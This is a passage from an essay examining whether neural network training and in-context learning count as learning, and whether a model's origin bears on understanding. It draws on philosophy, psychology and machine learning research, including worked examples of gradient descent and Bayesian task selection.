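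Lövdén and colleagues avoid this problem by including internal changes in their definition. They say a system learns when it processes information from its environment and this changes its properties in a way that alters what it could do and how it reacts to that information. De Houwer and colleagues object to definitions of this sort because changes inside an organism are hard to detect. This is a good objection for rats but a weaker one for networks, because researchers can read every weight, and Nanda and colleagues measured how the circuit grew. Lövdén and colleagues also avoid the word "experience", since few people would accept that computers experience anything. In Tom Mitchell's definition, however, the word can mean just the games a program has played.

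### Bringsjord's requirements

The logician Selmer Bringsjord and three colleagues argued in 2018 that machine learning is not real learning. They began with mathematics, where they say real learning has been going on in homes and schools since at least Euclid. In Kodelja's account, they hold that an agent has really learned a function f, which takes a whole number and returns a whole number, only if the agent

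1. understands the formal definition of f,
2. can produce f(x) for every whole number x, and
3. can prove that these values are correct.

Suppose f doubles a number. A pupil meets the conditions if she can say that f(x) is x + x, double any number we give her, and prove that her method always works. A small network trained on pairs such as 17 and 34 may double new numbers correctly, but it fails the conditions because it can't prove anything. The clock network fails them for the same reason.

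Current language models come closer to meeting the conditions than anything available in 2018. Rothschild notes that networks now solve problems from the Mathematical Olympiad, a competition that requires written proofs. Such a model could probably define doubling, double long numbers in writing and prove that the written method works. But the proof has to concern the method that produced the values. When Haiku answers 36 + 59 immediately, it combines an estimate with a last digit, and a proof that column addition works doesn't show that this method works. The proof is relevant only if the model writes out the columns and follows them. The first condition also contains the word "understands", so applying it requires first deciding what understanding is.

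The conditions also exclude most people. Few adults who can do long division could prove that it always gives the right answer, but we still say they have learned it. And no one can produce f(x) for every whole number, because some numbers have more digits than a person could read in a lifetime. If we don't require this of people, we shouldn't require it of models.

In *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019), Bringsjord and Govindarajulu give a more general standard. To learn something, an agent must believe it, be able to express a cogent justification for it, and be right. They say most of what is called learning in AI, including deep learning, is "nothing of the sort". Their standard suits theorems better than languages. A four-year-old who says "the keys are" rather than "the keys is" has learned something about English, although she can't justify her choice.

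Kodelja distinguishes learning that something is so from learning how to do something. Knowing French is largely knowing how, and some philosophers think that knowing how to do something is simply being able to do it. On their view, training that makes a model able to translate French has given it a kind of knowledge. So even someone who defines learning as acquiring knowledge can say that the model learned.

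Kodelja also concludes that machine learning is learning, though of a lower kind than Bringsjord has in mind. One example is Arthur Samuel's draughts program from the 1950s. One version only saved the board positions it encountered and their scores. It came to imitate master play in the opening but was always poor in the middle game. Another version, which generalised from its games, played weak openings but a good middle game. Kodelja reasons that if the memorising program learned by rote, as people sometimes do, then later programs that do more than memorise have learned too. Hamlyn could reply that even a child who learns her seven times table by rote understands what is going on, since she knows that she is reciting a table. The program had no such knowledge, so the comparison with human rote learning already assumes part of what Kodelja wants to show.

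Bringsjord and colleagues also argued that really learning creative writing requires a writer to produce stories repeatedly, learn from how people react to and analyse them, and then produce more. They found it hard to imagine even future machine learning doing this. Posttraining on people's rankings now does part of it, though a ranking gives much less information than an editor's notes would.

### Learning by association

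Many people who deny that training is learning say that it only adjusts associations. But psychologists commonly count conditioning as learning, and one influential theory of conditioning describes an adjustment very like the one in a simple network. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published it in 1972. For each signal that is present, such as a bell,

change in V = rate × (λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of the association between that signal and food, ΣV is the total for all the signals present, and λ is 1 if food arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the rate is 0.5. The first time food follows the bell, V rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 the next time, and then to 0.875. The steps get smaller because the error does. If the bell already predicts the food perfectly and we add a light, the error is zero, so the light gains no strength. Experimenters have found this effect in animals and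 call it blocking.

Gradient descent follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule in a network with one layer of weights and a squared error. Rothschild quotes Rescorla calling the two rules "virtually identical". A transformer needs backpropagation to carry the error through its many layers, but the error at its output has a similar form. For the token that came next, the error is 1 minus the probability the model gave that token.

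Rothschild assumes that training is learning and asks what its success suggests about people. Associationists such as Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner thought that one or two gradual mechanisms could explain a wide range of abilities. Critics answered that such mechanisms were too weak. In 2002, for example, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why networks that learn this way could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild thinks this objection is no longer plausible, because gradient-based training has produced networks that handle language, images and strategic games.

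This removes one reason for denying that training is learning, namely that adjusting associations could never produce anything impressive. It doesn't answer Hamlyn, who denies that conditioning is learning. The shared formula is weak evidence that dogs and networks learn in the same way. De Houwer and colleagues warn against inferring a mechanism from the effect. A dog that salivates at a bell may have formed an association, or something more like the belief that food follows bells. Rothschild treats whether networks are good models of human learners as a question for experiments, and notes that networks train on vastly more data than any person encounters. But on the functional definition, training can be learning even if no animal learns by the same mechanism.

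### Who chooses the lessons

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, compare current systems with a toddler who has a new toy. She may try it at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or stop and imagine what she could do with it. A language model in pretraining has no such choices. We can see what people supply from the way Dupoux and colleagues write down learning from observation:

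(input, target) = G(x), for x drawn from D

best weights = those that minimise the average of L(f(input), target)

D is the data, G turns each piece of data into an input and a target, and L is the loss. For a language model, G cuts off a text at some point and takes the next token as the target. Engineers choose all three and decide when pretraining stops and posttraining begins.

A model's weights stay fixed after release. If a country then changes its law on when an offer lapses, the model will keep applying the old rule unless developers train it again or someone gives it the new statute. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a larger training set can't solve this problem, because the world always contains new cases and keeps changing. They describe learning in current AI systems as "outsourced" to human experts.

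This is a serious limitation, but it doesn't show that no learning happens in training. Dupoux and colleagues themselves use the term "learning from observation" both for training on text and for what infants do. At six months, infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and become less sensitive to the others. They didn't choose which faces to see or decide to specialise, yet psychologists regard this as learning. A pupil also learns when her school chooses the books, exercises and timetable. But she would go on learning if the school closed, whereas a network would stop improving if its training program stopped.

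Dupoux and colleagues propose to build autonomous learners with two nested processes. An outer process, modelled on evolution, would find a good starting state and a good way of switching between kinds of learning. An inner process would then learn during the system's lifetime. If evolution gave children their curiosity, then receiving goals from outside can't by itself disqualify a learner. Dupoux and colleagues put more weight on the child's ability to keep using those goals to choose what to learn next.

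### Learning from consequences

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn from what people have written and not from the consequences of their own actions. In a 2025 interview that Rothschild quotes, he said that supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer, doesn't happen in nature. Dupoux and colleagues cite Sutton and David Silver for the related worry that a system can't learn anything beyond what people already know unless it interacts with an environment.

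The objection is accurate about pretraining, where a model's predictions cannot affect what it reads next. Suppose a training text says "The bridge is closed" and the model gave "open" a probability of 0.9. The loss is high and the optimiser changes the weights, but the next input is still the rest of the same text. By contrast, a squirrel that jumps for a branch and misses lands on the ground and has to deal with whatever is there.

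Reinforcement learning is different. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward, which Dupoux and colleagues write as

J = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action, r is the reward and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 after ten steps counts as about 0.35. When a language model writes a program, the state can be the text so far and the action can be the next token. The reward might be 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If the model can run its code before it finishes, the error messages become part of the text it continues from.

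In reinforcement learning, the weights change because of what the model did, so the objection no longer applies in its simplest form. Reinforcement learning can also go beyond what people know. Dupoux and colleagues accept that it can discover truly novel solutions, citing Silver and colleagues' work on a program that mastered Go without human knowledge.

But a language model usually begins reinforcement learning after pretraining on human text, so much of what it can do still comes from that text. The rewards also contain little information. A pass-or-fail verdict on a 1,000-token program provides at most one bit, whereas a 1,000-token text provides a target at almost every token. Dupoux and colleagues describe learning from action as notoriously inefficient in its use of data. People also have to build the test, and a model that fails it receives a score of zero rather than a real-world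 consequence. Once developers release the model and stop training it, its mistakes no longer change its weights, so a chatbot that sends a tourist to a closed bridge does not learn from the error.

Rothschild thinks Sutton distinguishes too sharply between learning in school and learning in nature. An animal may constantly predict what it is about to sense, and what it then senses is the right answer. A squirrel that expects a nut under a leaf and finds nothing has received a correction without a teacher. There is also evidence that dopamine signals in mammals track the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. So learning to predict may be part of how animals learn from consequences. But unlike the squirrel, which chose which leaf to lift, a model in pretraining doesn't choose its text.

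### Training as evolution

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that training a network should be compared with evolution, which took billions of years to shape human DNA, rather than with what a person learns in a lifetime. Training takes far more text than any person reads, happens in a phase separate from use, and can make the network abruptly lose one skill while it acquires another, whereas a person can pick up a new skill from an explanation or a few examples. Buckman compares the network's use of its prompt with lifetime learning.

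The comparison explains why it is misleading to count a child's sentences against a model's trillions of words. The child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, while the network starts with random weights. It also explains why a system could need an enormous amount of data to build and very little to adapt to a new task. (Whether such adaptation deserves the name "learning" is a separate question.)

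There is a mathematical connection as well. Buckman notes that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. In one standard form of this result,

change in average trait = heritable variance × slope of log fitness

If the variance in leg length in a population is 4 square centimetres, and each extra centimetre raises the logarithm of average fitness by 0.05, average leg length increases by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 centimetres in a generation. *Evolutionary Connectionism* reports that some formal models of natural selection have the same mathematical structure as some models of learning.

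This connection casts doubt on the "not" in Buckman's title, because a process can be both selection and learning if the two have the same structure. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer says that evolution itself could count as learning, with the species as the learner. In 2013, he and his colleagues had defined learning as adaptation within an individual's lifetime, which excludes evolution. Under that definition, whether training counts as learning depends on whether the network is one individual or a line of descendants. One individual seems more natural, since the same network persists while its weights change, and it has no offspring.

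Gradient descent and natural selection also work differently. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, and selection acts on how well whole organisms survive and reproduce. If every member of a population had the same genes, there would be no heritable variance, and selection could not shift the population's average traits, however strong it was. Gradient descent needs only one network, and backpropagation calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss. Buckman acknowledges that gradient descent is vastly more efficient than natural selection. Evolution strategies, which score many slightly different copies of a network, are more like natural selection.

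The comparison between training and evolution is weakest on what gets stored. The human genome has roughly 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds about 0.8 gigabytes. A 14-gigabyte model with 7 billion weights is about 18 times as large, and many models are larger still. Buckman raises this difficulty and suggests that training may pack more into weights than evolution packs into DNA. One reader of the essay replied that the essential part of a model is probably much smaller than its full set of weights. That may be so, but genes and training also differ in what they determine. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections, more than 10,000 for every bit in the genome, so genes can't set the strength of each one. They have to specify how the brain grows and learns, whereas training sets every weight.

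As Buckman also admits, a language model at the start of a conversation is far more advanced than a newborn baby. It can already write French and name the capital of Mongolia, abilities no baby inherits. A child of French parents who grows up in a Japanese family speaks Japanese, because the particular language a child speaks depends on what the child hears, not on genes. Evolution may be the better comparison for whatever general structure a network needs before it can pick up any language, but a model gets its French vocabulary and grammar from French text, much as a child gets them from French speech.

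## Whether a network with fixed weights can learn

The argument for crediting the training procedure with the learning is that a forward pass doesn't change a network's weights. Yet a model can pick up a task during a conversation, when no training procedure is running. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, use prompts of up to a dozen short remarks, each followed by a label. A complaint about cold soup is labeled "bar", and a remark about a lovely evening with friends is labeled "foo". When the prompt ends with a new complaint, the model answers "bar". It can't have learned this pairing from its training text, because the labels were chosen arbitrarily.

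Researchers call this in-context learning, a name that, like "machine learning", already implies that learning takes place. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term to Brown and colleagues in 2020, who meant a model's ability to use knowledge from pretraining to infer and perform a new task from its context alone. Much of the dispute is about how much of this ability comes from pretraining and how much from the context.

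### What changes while the weights stay the same

An attention head scores an earlier token's relevance by multiplying that token's key vector by the current token's query vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results. It then mixes information from each earlier token's value vector. Chat software usually stores a conversation's keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This store grows as the conversation goes on, while the weights that produce the keys and values stay the same.

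Gao and Gao traced how the examples change these activations in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. About 20 attention heads in the middle layers copy the class of each remark (such as pleasant or unpleasant) into the activations at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about 90 heads in later layers compare the class of the new remark with the classes at the earlier labels, and copy the labels whose classes match.

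The researchers tested this account by replacing one remark in a six-example prompt with a remark of the opposite class, leaving its label unchanged. This cut the odds in favour of the correct answer by a factor of about 18, a drop of 2.87 in the log odds. They then reran the original prompt, but in nine of the later layers they replaced the keys at the labels with those from the altered prompt. This alone produced 2.35 of the 2.87 drop. Substituting a different remark of the same class hardly affected the answer. So the examples leave a specific trace in the activations, and the model's answer depends on it. The study covers only sorting sentences under two labels, and writing a sonnet in the style of three others may well work differently.

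### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

The strongest reason to call this learning is that attention can carry out a step of gradient descent, the same rule that developers use to train networks. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3. One way to predict the missing output is to fit a line y = w · x to the pairs. We can start with a slope of 0 and take one step of size 0.2 on half the summed squared error:

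loss = ½ Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

At w = 0, the derivative of the loss is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. The step therefore gives

new w = 0 + 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2

and the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

An attention head can get the same answer without computing a slope. Let each x be a key, each y a value, and the new input 3 the query. The relevance scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. Multiplying each value by its score and adding gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. If the head's weights include a factor of 0.2, the output is 6. The two methods compute the same sum with the brackets in different places:

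(0.2 × Σ yᵢxᵢ) × 3 = 0.2 × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × 3)

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved a general version of this, in which the inputs and outputs can be vectors and the starting slope need not be zero. (They average the loss over the examples instead of adding it up, so with two pairs their step size would be 0.4.)

The head in this example uses linear attention, which skips the step that turns scores into proportions. Ordinary attention would turn scores of 3 and 6 into proportions of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the mixture of the values 2 and 4 would be about 3.9. Such a mixture can't exceed 4 unless a later weight scales it up.

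The step size of 0.2 also happens to suit these two pairs. If we add the pair (3, 6), which lies on the same line, the step gives a slope of 0.2 × 28 = 5.6, and the prediction for 3 is 16.8. Gradient descent with that step size would give the same wrong answer.

So far this shows only that someone could choose such weights. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small networks on a stream of random linear problems, most with ten example pairs, never repeating a problem. After training, a network with one layer of linear attention made nearly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the constructed ones so well that the average of the two sets worked equally well. Both sets also did worse in the same way on problems outside the range used in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a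 variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. With ordinary attention, the resemblance was weaker.

The construction assumes that each input and its output arrive together as a single token, which is not how text is organised. But when von Oswald and colleagues gave a two-layer network the inputs and outputs as separate tokens, the first layer seemed to learn to merge neighbouring tokens, and the whole network then matched one step of gradient descent.

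These small networks complicate the division between a network and the procedure that changes it. Training produced a network whose forward pass carries out a training step of its own on an implicit line. The network's weights are fixed, like those of any finished model, but it is hard to describe what it does with the pairs without mentioning an error and a correction.

### Whether large language models do this too

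Von Oswald and colleagues said their findings were restricted to small transformers and simple regression problems, and expected them to explain only part of a complex process. Others went further, claiming that in-context learning in large language models is a hidden form of fine-tuning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that proving some weights can carry out gradient descent doesn't show that pretraining on ordinary text produces such weights. Researchers had trained the small networks only on the kind of problem later used to test them.

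Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. In a model of that size, more than 99.99 per cent of the numbers in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, whereas the real matrices are far less sparse. This comparison is probably the weaker part of their case because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, many different sets of weights can compute the same thing.

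The order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples ignores their order, just as 2 + 8 equals 8 + 2 in the worked example. Language models often give different answers when the same examples appear in a different order. Gradient descent that takes one example at a time does depend on order, so Shen and colleagues tested that too. Across ten orderings of eight examples, LLaMA-7B's output varied significantly more when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on them.

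The two methods also differed in how many examples they needed. Fine-tuning on eight labelled news stories gave 42 per cent accuracy at sorting stories by topic, and fine-tuning on 512 gave 69 per cent. A few examples in the prompt were enough for comparable performance. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the task from the examples and then use what it learned about that task in training.

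These results are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt acts on LLaMA-7B as fine-tuning would. They don't rule out gradient descent on some smaller set of quantities inside the model, because Shen and colleagues could test only a few of the candidates. The researchers call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

### A prompt as a change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) found a connection that doesn't depend on linear attention or a special kind of task. It concerns the part of each layer that processes tokens separately, after attention. Suppose this part multiplies its input by a weight of 3, and that for some token, attention supplies 2 without context and 5 with it. With the context, the result is 3 × 5 = 15. Without the context, a weight of 7.5 would give the same result, since 7.5 × 2 = 15. For this token, then, the context has the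 same effect as adding 4.5 to the weight.

In a real layer, the weights form a matrix W and attention supplies a vector. If that vector is a without the context and a′ with it, the smallest change to W that has the same effect is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

This is a rank-1 change, so it alters the layer's response only to the part of an input that lies along a single direction. Dherin and colleagues checked a version for several layers on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, and the outputs agreed to within about a millionth. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to positions other than the last token and to more realistic layers, but they too tested it only on simple regression.

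The theorem requires that a is not zero, which is a mild condition. A more important limit is that the weight change depends on the token. For another token, if attention supplies 4 without the context and 5 with it, the matching change is 0.75 instead of 4.5. So no single new set of weights can replace the context exactly. Dherin and colleagues found one that approximates it by fitting a single change to as many as 100 different inputs, but they tried this only with a one-layer network on regression problems.

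The computer never calculates these weight changes. They describe a different computation that would have given the same output. Such a description also exists for a network with random weights, which learns nothing from a prompt, so the equivalence alone can't show learning. Dherin and colleagues also write the effect of successive tokens as a series of gradient steps, but they acknowledge that this form follows from algebra, since any series of additions can be written that way. Their better evidence comes from an experiment on a trained regression network, where the changes implied by a growing prompt pointed in much the same direction as those made by fine-tuning on the same examples, and reduced the error in a similar way.

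Given the theorem, it isn't enough to argue that a prompt can't do what training does because training changes weights. The output for the current token is exactly the same either way, so anyone who makes this argument has to explain why it matters how the computer produces that output. The best answer is that a real change of weights would also affect the next user's conversation.

### Selecting a task the model already knows

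On a rival account, the examples in a prompt only affect which of its existing abilities a model uses, and teach it nothing. Suppose a prompt reads "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo". The task could be to name either the capital or the largest city. The next line is "Turkey: Ankara", which fits only the first task, since Ankara is not Turkey's largest city. If the model gave the two tasks equal odds before this line, and assigns "Ankara" a probability of 0.95 under the first and 0.02 under the second, it should now put the probability that the task is to name capitals at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02), or about 98 per cent. The line has helped the model identify what the user wants without adding to its knowledge of geography.

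*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposes that in-context learning works like this. Adding up over the possible tasks,

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

For "Australia", the answer "Canberra" gets a probability of 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 0.93. More examples concentrate the probability on one task. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that under certain assumptions a model can pick up tasks efficiently in this way if its pretraining data was a mixture of tasks. They concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

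Some of the benefit of examples may come simply from reminding the model of text it memorised in training. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found in *Memorization in In-Context Learning* that examples in a prompt bring out memorised text, and that when examples improved performance, the improvement correlated strongly with the amount of memorised text. Examples brought out this text most effectively without their labels. It is hard to see how a model could learn a new labelling rule from unlabelled examples, so this result fits the idea that they act as reminders. But the link between memorisation and performance is a correlation, and it concerns material that was in the training data.

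Arbitrary labels are harder for the selection account to explain. Gao and Gao's models already distinguished complaints from compliments, but the link between complaints and "bar" was new. A defender could reply, probably correctly, that pretraining taught the models a more general task, such as "give the label that similar remarks got", and that the prompt only selects this task and fills in the details. But filling in the details is a good part of what we mean by learning. A child who already knows that animals have names still learns something when she hears that this one is called a lemur.

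The same problem arises with the straight lines. A network trained on random slopes could be said to select one of the infinitely many lines it was prepared for. But a statistician who fits a line to a table of measurements also selects from infinitely many lines, and we say that she found something out. Selecting among a few tasks that the model already performs well looks unlike learning, but selection looks more like learning as the differences between the candidates get smaller. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, treat selection and generalisation within a single theory and find a trade-off between them. Pretraining data in which unusual cases are relatively common makes a model better at identifying the right task when conditions shift, but worse at generalising from a few examples.

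### De Wynter's tests

To find out how much a model can get from examples alone, researchers have to use tasks on which old knowledge gives little help. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, did this on a large scale. The definition comes from a branch of mathematics called learning theory. A learner has learned a task if, after seeing examples, it probably makes few errors on new cases. In symbols,

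P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the error rate we are willing to accept and δ is the risk that the learner exceeds it. In de Wynter's version this must hold even when the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples, for instance when the mazes get bigger. That is stricter than the usual textbook version, in which both come from the same distribution. But the definition says nothing about where the learner keeps what it has learned, so a model with fixed weights can meet it.

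De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. Programs generated the data from arbitrary symbols so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about English in training. De Wynter also deliberately mislabelled 5 per cent of the data, so a model that had learned the task could score at most about 95 per cent. A higher score would suggest that it had memorised the answers. The table shows the average score across models on five of the tasks, using the best kind of prompt.

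| Task | Question | Language models | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% |
| Parity | Does the string have an even number of zeros? | 80% | 95% |
| Stack | Do these operations turn one string into the other? | 73% | 72% |
| Reversal | Is one string the other written backwards? | 61% | 72% |
| Maze | Do these moves lead from the start to the exit? | 63% | Not tested |

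Guessing would get about 50 per cent on all of these. The conventional methods, such as decision trees, trained on 2,000 examples, so their results are less impressive than they look. Accuracy was usually best with 50 to 100 examples in the prompt, many more than the handful people often say is enough.

When de Wynter replaced the words of the instructions with random ones, the models' accuracy was very low with few examples but came close to normal as the number of examples increased. The models must therefore have been getting the task from the examples, though this doesn't settle whether they learned it there or selected one they already knew.

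Accuracy fell as the test cases differed more from the examples. It fell most steeply when the prompt told the model to write out its steps, although such prompts also gave the best results on four of the tasks. Performance also varied across related tasks, with a gap of 31 percentage points between pattern matching and the maze. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning but not a robust one, because the models pick up statistical features of the examples instead of the rule that produced them.

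That seems fair for these four models, which date from 2023 and 2024. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and expects them to do better but remain brittle. Requiring robustness would also exclude much human learning. A pupil who subtracts whenever he sees the word "left" has learned something from his exercises, even though the rule fails when "left" means a direction.

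### When the change disappears

Suppose a model has inferred from a prompt that complaints are labelled "bar". When the conversation ends, the software can delete the stored keys and values, which leaves the model exactly as it was before. The loss doesn't by itself mean that the model didn't learn. Someone who learns a card game at a party and forgets the rules by the following week still learned it. The definitions that seem to fit training, such as Tom Mitchell's, set no minimum time for an improvement to last.

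A deeper objection is that nothing in the model changed even during the conversation. A calculator gives 5 for 2 + 3 and 6 for 2 + 4, and nobody says that it learned anything in between, because it only received a different input. A prompt with twelve examples is also just a longer input than a prompt with none. The stored activations don't alter this, because everything the model seems to remember is in the text. The software could discard the activations after every token and recompute them from the transcript, and the model would write the same reply apart from rounding errors.

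This is a good objection to saying that the trained model alone has learned. It is weaker against saying that the model and its transcript together have learned, a combination Chen and colleagues would call an embedded system. That system changes as the transcript grows, and this makes it better at the task. It also does more than look up answers, since the prompt doesn't give the label for a new complaint. There is much less reason to speak of learning if the prompt contains only a train timetable and the question is when the next train leaves.

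### Notes, memory and weights that change in use

The simplest way to make a change last is to save some text. Software can write notes about a conversation to a file and put the relevant ones into later prompts, and some chatbots offer this as a memory feature. One advantage is that people can read, correct and delete the notes. But Hernández-Lobato (2026) points out in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* that a conventional model has to reread such material on every request and discards the result each time.

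Saving notes also doesn't count as learning if the model doesn't use them. The LEGO-Prover system stores lemmas, small mathematical results meant to help with later proofs. *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (2026) found no evidence that the system directly reused the lemmas, and some evidence that it didn't adapt them either. A growing file is therefore weak evidence of learning unless later answers depend on its contents.

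The alternative is to write new information into the weights. Inc. Russia describes a method called Synapse, from the Georgia Institute of Technology. The researchers tested it on invented events from the 2030s, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup, because these could not have been in any model's training data. A language model writes news articles and questions about the events, and the researchers fine-tune another model on them. Gemma 3, one of the models fine-tuned this way, then answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly, against 54 per cent with a rival method. The gain was largest on questions that required connecting several events. For exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, searching an external database still worked better, much as a historian who understands a war well may still look up the dates.

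Synapse still relies on a separate round of training. Hernández-Lobato proposes an architecture in which a second network turns the conversation into a low-rank change to the weights and keeps revising that change during the session. The model would then actually make a weight change similar to the one that Dherin and colleagues describe only as a mathematical equivalent.

Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method proposed by Google researchers in which a model alternates between waking and what they call sleep. While awake, the model holds new information in short-term components. During sleep, it takes no input, moves that information into slower-changing weights, and trains on examples that it generates itself. In tests on a sequence of languages the model had never seen, it forgot almost nothing of the earlier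 languages, whereas standard fine-tuning caused forgetting.

In all these methods, people designed the procedure that changes the weights. Fan, He and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, left that to the model. They gave a model its own 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics and a workspace for running code, but no training tools. The model had to work out what was going wrong and which weights to change. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

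If other researchers can replicate this result, it will be the clearest case of a network that supplies its own updating procedure. The model's forward passes determined the new weights, although other software had to write them into the file and people had provided the grades. The work appeared as a preprint in November 2026, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

Little of this had reached ordinary users by late 2026. That September, Hernández-Lobato still described frozen weights as normal for a deployed model, and Search Engine Journal wrote that Google's sleep method might ship. But retraining a model on feedback from its users was already a commercial service. Inc. Russia reported in November that Trajectory had opened a platform that automatically retrains an open model using feedback on its performance in a customer's software. One customer, Harvey, was using the platform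 to train models to analyse contracts.

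## Whether a model's origin or lack of experience rules out understanding

A separate training program sets a network's weights, and the developers may delete that program before anyone uses the model with its weights fixed. Some people conclude that the network never learned French or physics and so can't understand them. That conclusion needs a premise linking understanding to learning, and people easily confuse three candidates: that whatever understands a subject must have learned it, that it must have the right history, whether or not that history involved learning, or that it must be able to keep learning.

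### A copied file and a man from a swamp

Suppose a company trains a model in Oregon and copies its weights to a computer in Dublin. The copy never went through training, but it has the same weights, so it gives the same answers apart from rounding errors. Companies routinely make such copies.

In his 1987 essay "Knowing One's Own Mind", the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, goes home, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson held that Swampman recognises no one, because he has never met anyone, and that he means nothing by "house", because he never learned the word.

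| Possible condition on understanding | Copied weights | Swampman |
|---|---|---|
| It must itself have learned | Not met | Not met |
| It must have the right history | Met, if a copy inherits the history of the original | Not met |
| It must be able to go on learning | Met only if someone trains the copy | Met |

Suppose a model is trained in Oregon and its file is copied to Dublin. If only things that have learned can understand, the Oregon model might understand French while the Dublin copy did not, although both produce the same sentences by the same steps. Few people would accept that. A defender of the learning requirement could reply that a model is like a novel, which is one work however many copies are printed, so the Dublin file is a copy of the thing that learned. That is reasonable, but it means accepting that a file can understand because another file was trained.

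Even in people, understanding may not require having learned. Imagine a surgeon who could rearrange a woman's synapses overnight to match those of a French speaker. She wouldn't have learned French in any ordinary sense, but we would still treat her as understanding it, for example by letting her order dinner in Paris. Learning seems to be the usual way of coming to understand something, not part of what understanding is. The compiled transformer that sorts numbers never learned to sort, but if it doesn't understand sorting, that is more likely because it can do so little else.

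### What a history can settle

It is more plausible that a thing's history determines what it is about. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention a photograph of an identical twin, which shows one twin and not the other although it resembles both perfectly. Chen and colleagues give a similar example about an AI therapist that has come to know a patient called Alex. It has never dealt with another woman, Alex B., but she is so like Alex that the same conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. We may want to say that the system understands Alex and not Alex B. If so, the reason is that its information came from Alex. Its structure and abilities can't be the reason, because it would help Alex B. just as well.

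Teleological theories of content explain what a state is about by its function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive. Goldstein and Levinstein, following the philosopher Karen Neander, apply this to toads, which have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. These states helped toads catch flies, so natural selection favoured them, and on this theory that is why they represent such objects.

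Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of artificial selection, because it keeps weights that lower the loss and discards others. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards a lower loss, but they don't think the difference matters, because either process gives us a standard for what a state is supposed to do. On this view, the training procedure helps give the network its content. The procedure lies outside the network, but this is no objection, because the selection that shaped a toad's visual system also lay outside the toad.

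The harder question is what training selects states to represent. Suppose that in the training text a sentence about the Great Wall of China ends with a popular falsehood 80 per cent of the time and with the truth 20 per cent of the time. A network that gives the falsehood a probability of 0.8 and the truth 0.2 has an average loss of

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

A network that gives the truth a probability of 0.99 and the falsehood 0.01 has an average loss of about 3.69. So at this point in the sentence, pretraining favours internal states that track what people write over states that track the wall itself. Millière and Buckner, citing Patrick Butlin, agree that next-token prediction doesn't seem to be the right kind of selection process for producing representations of the world.

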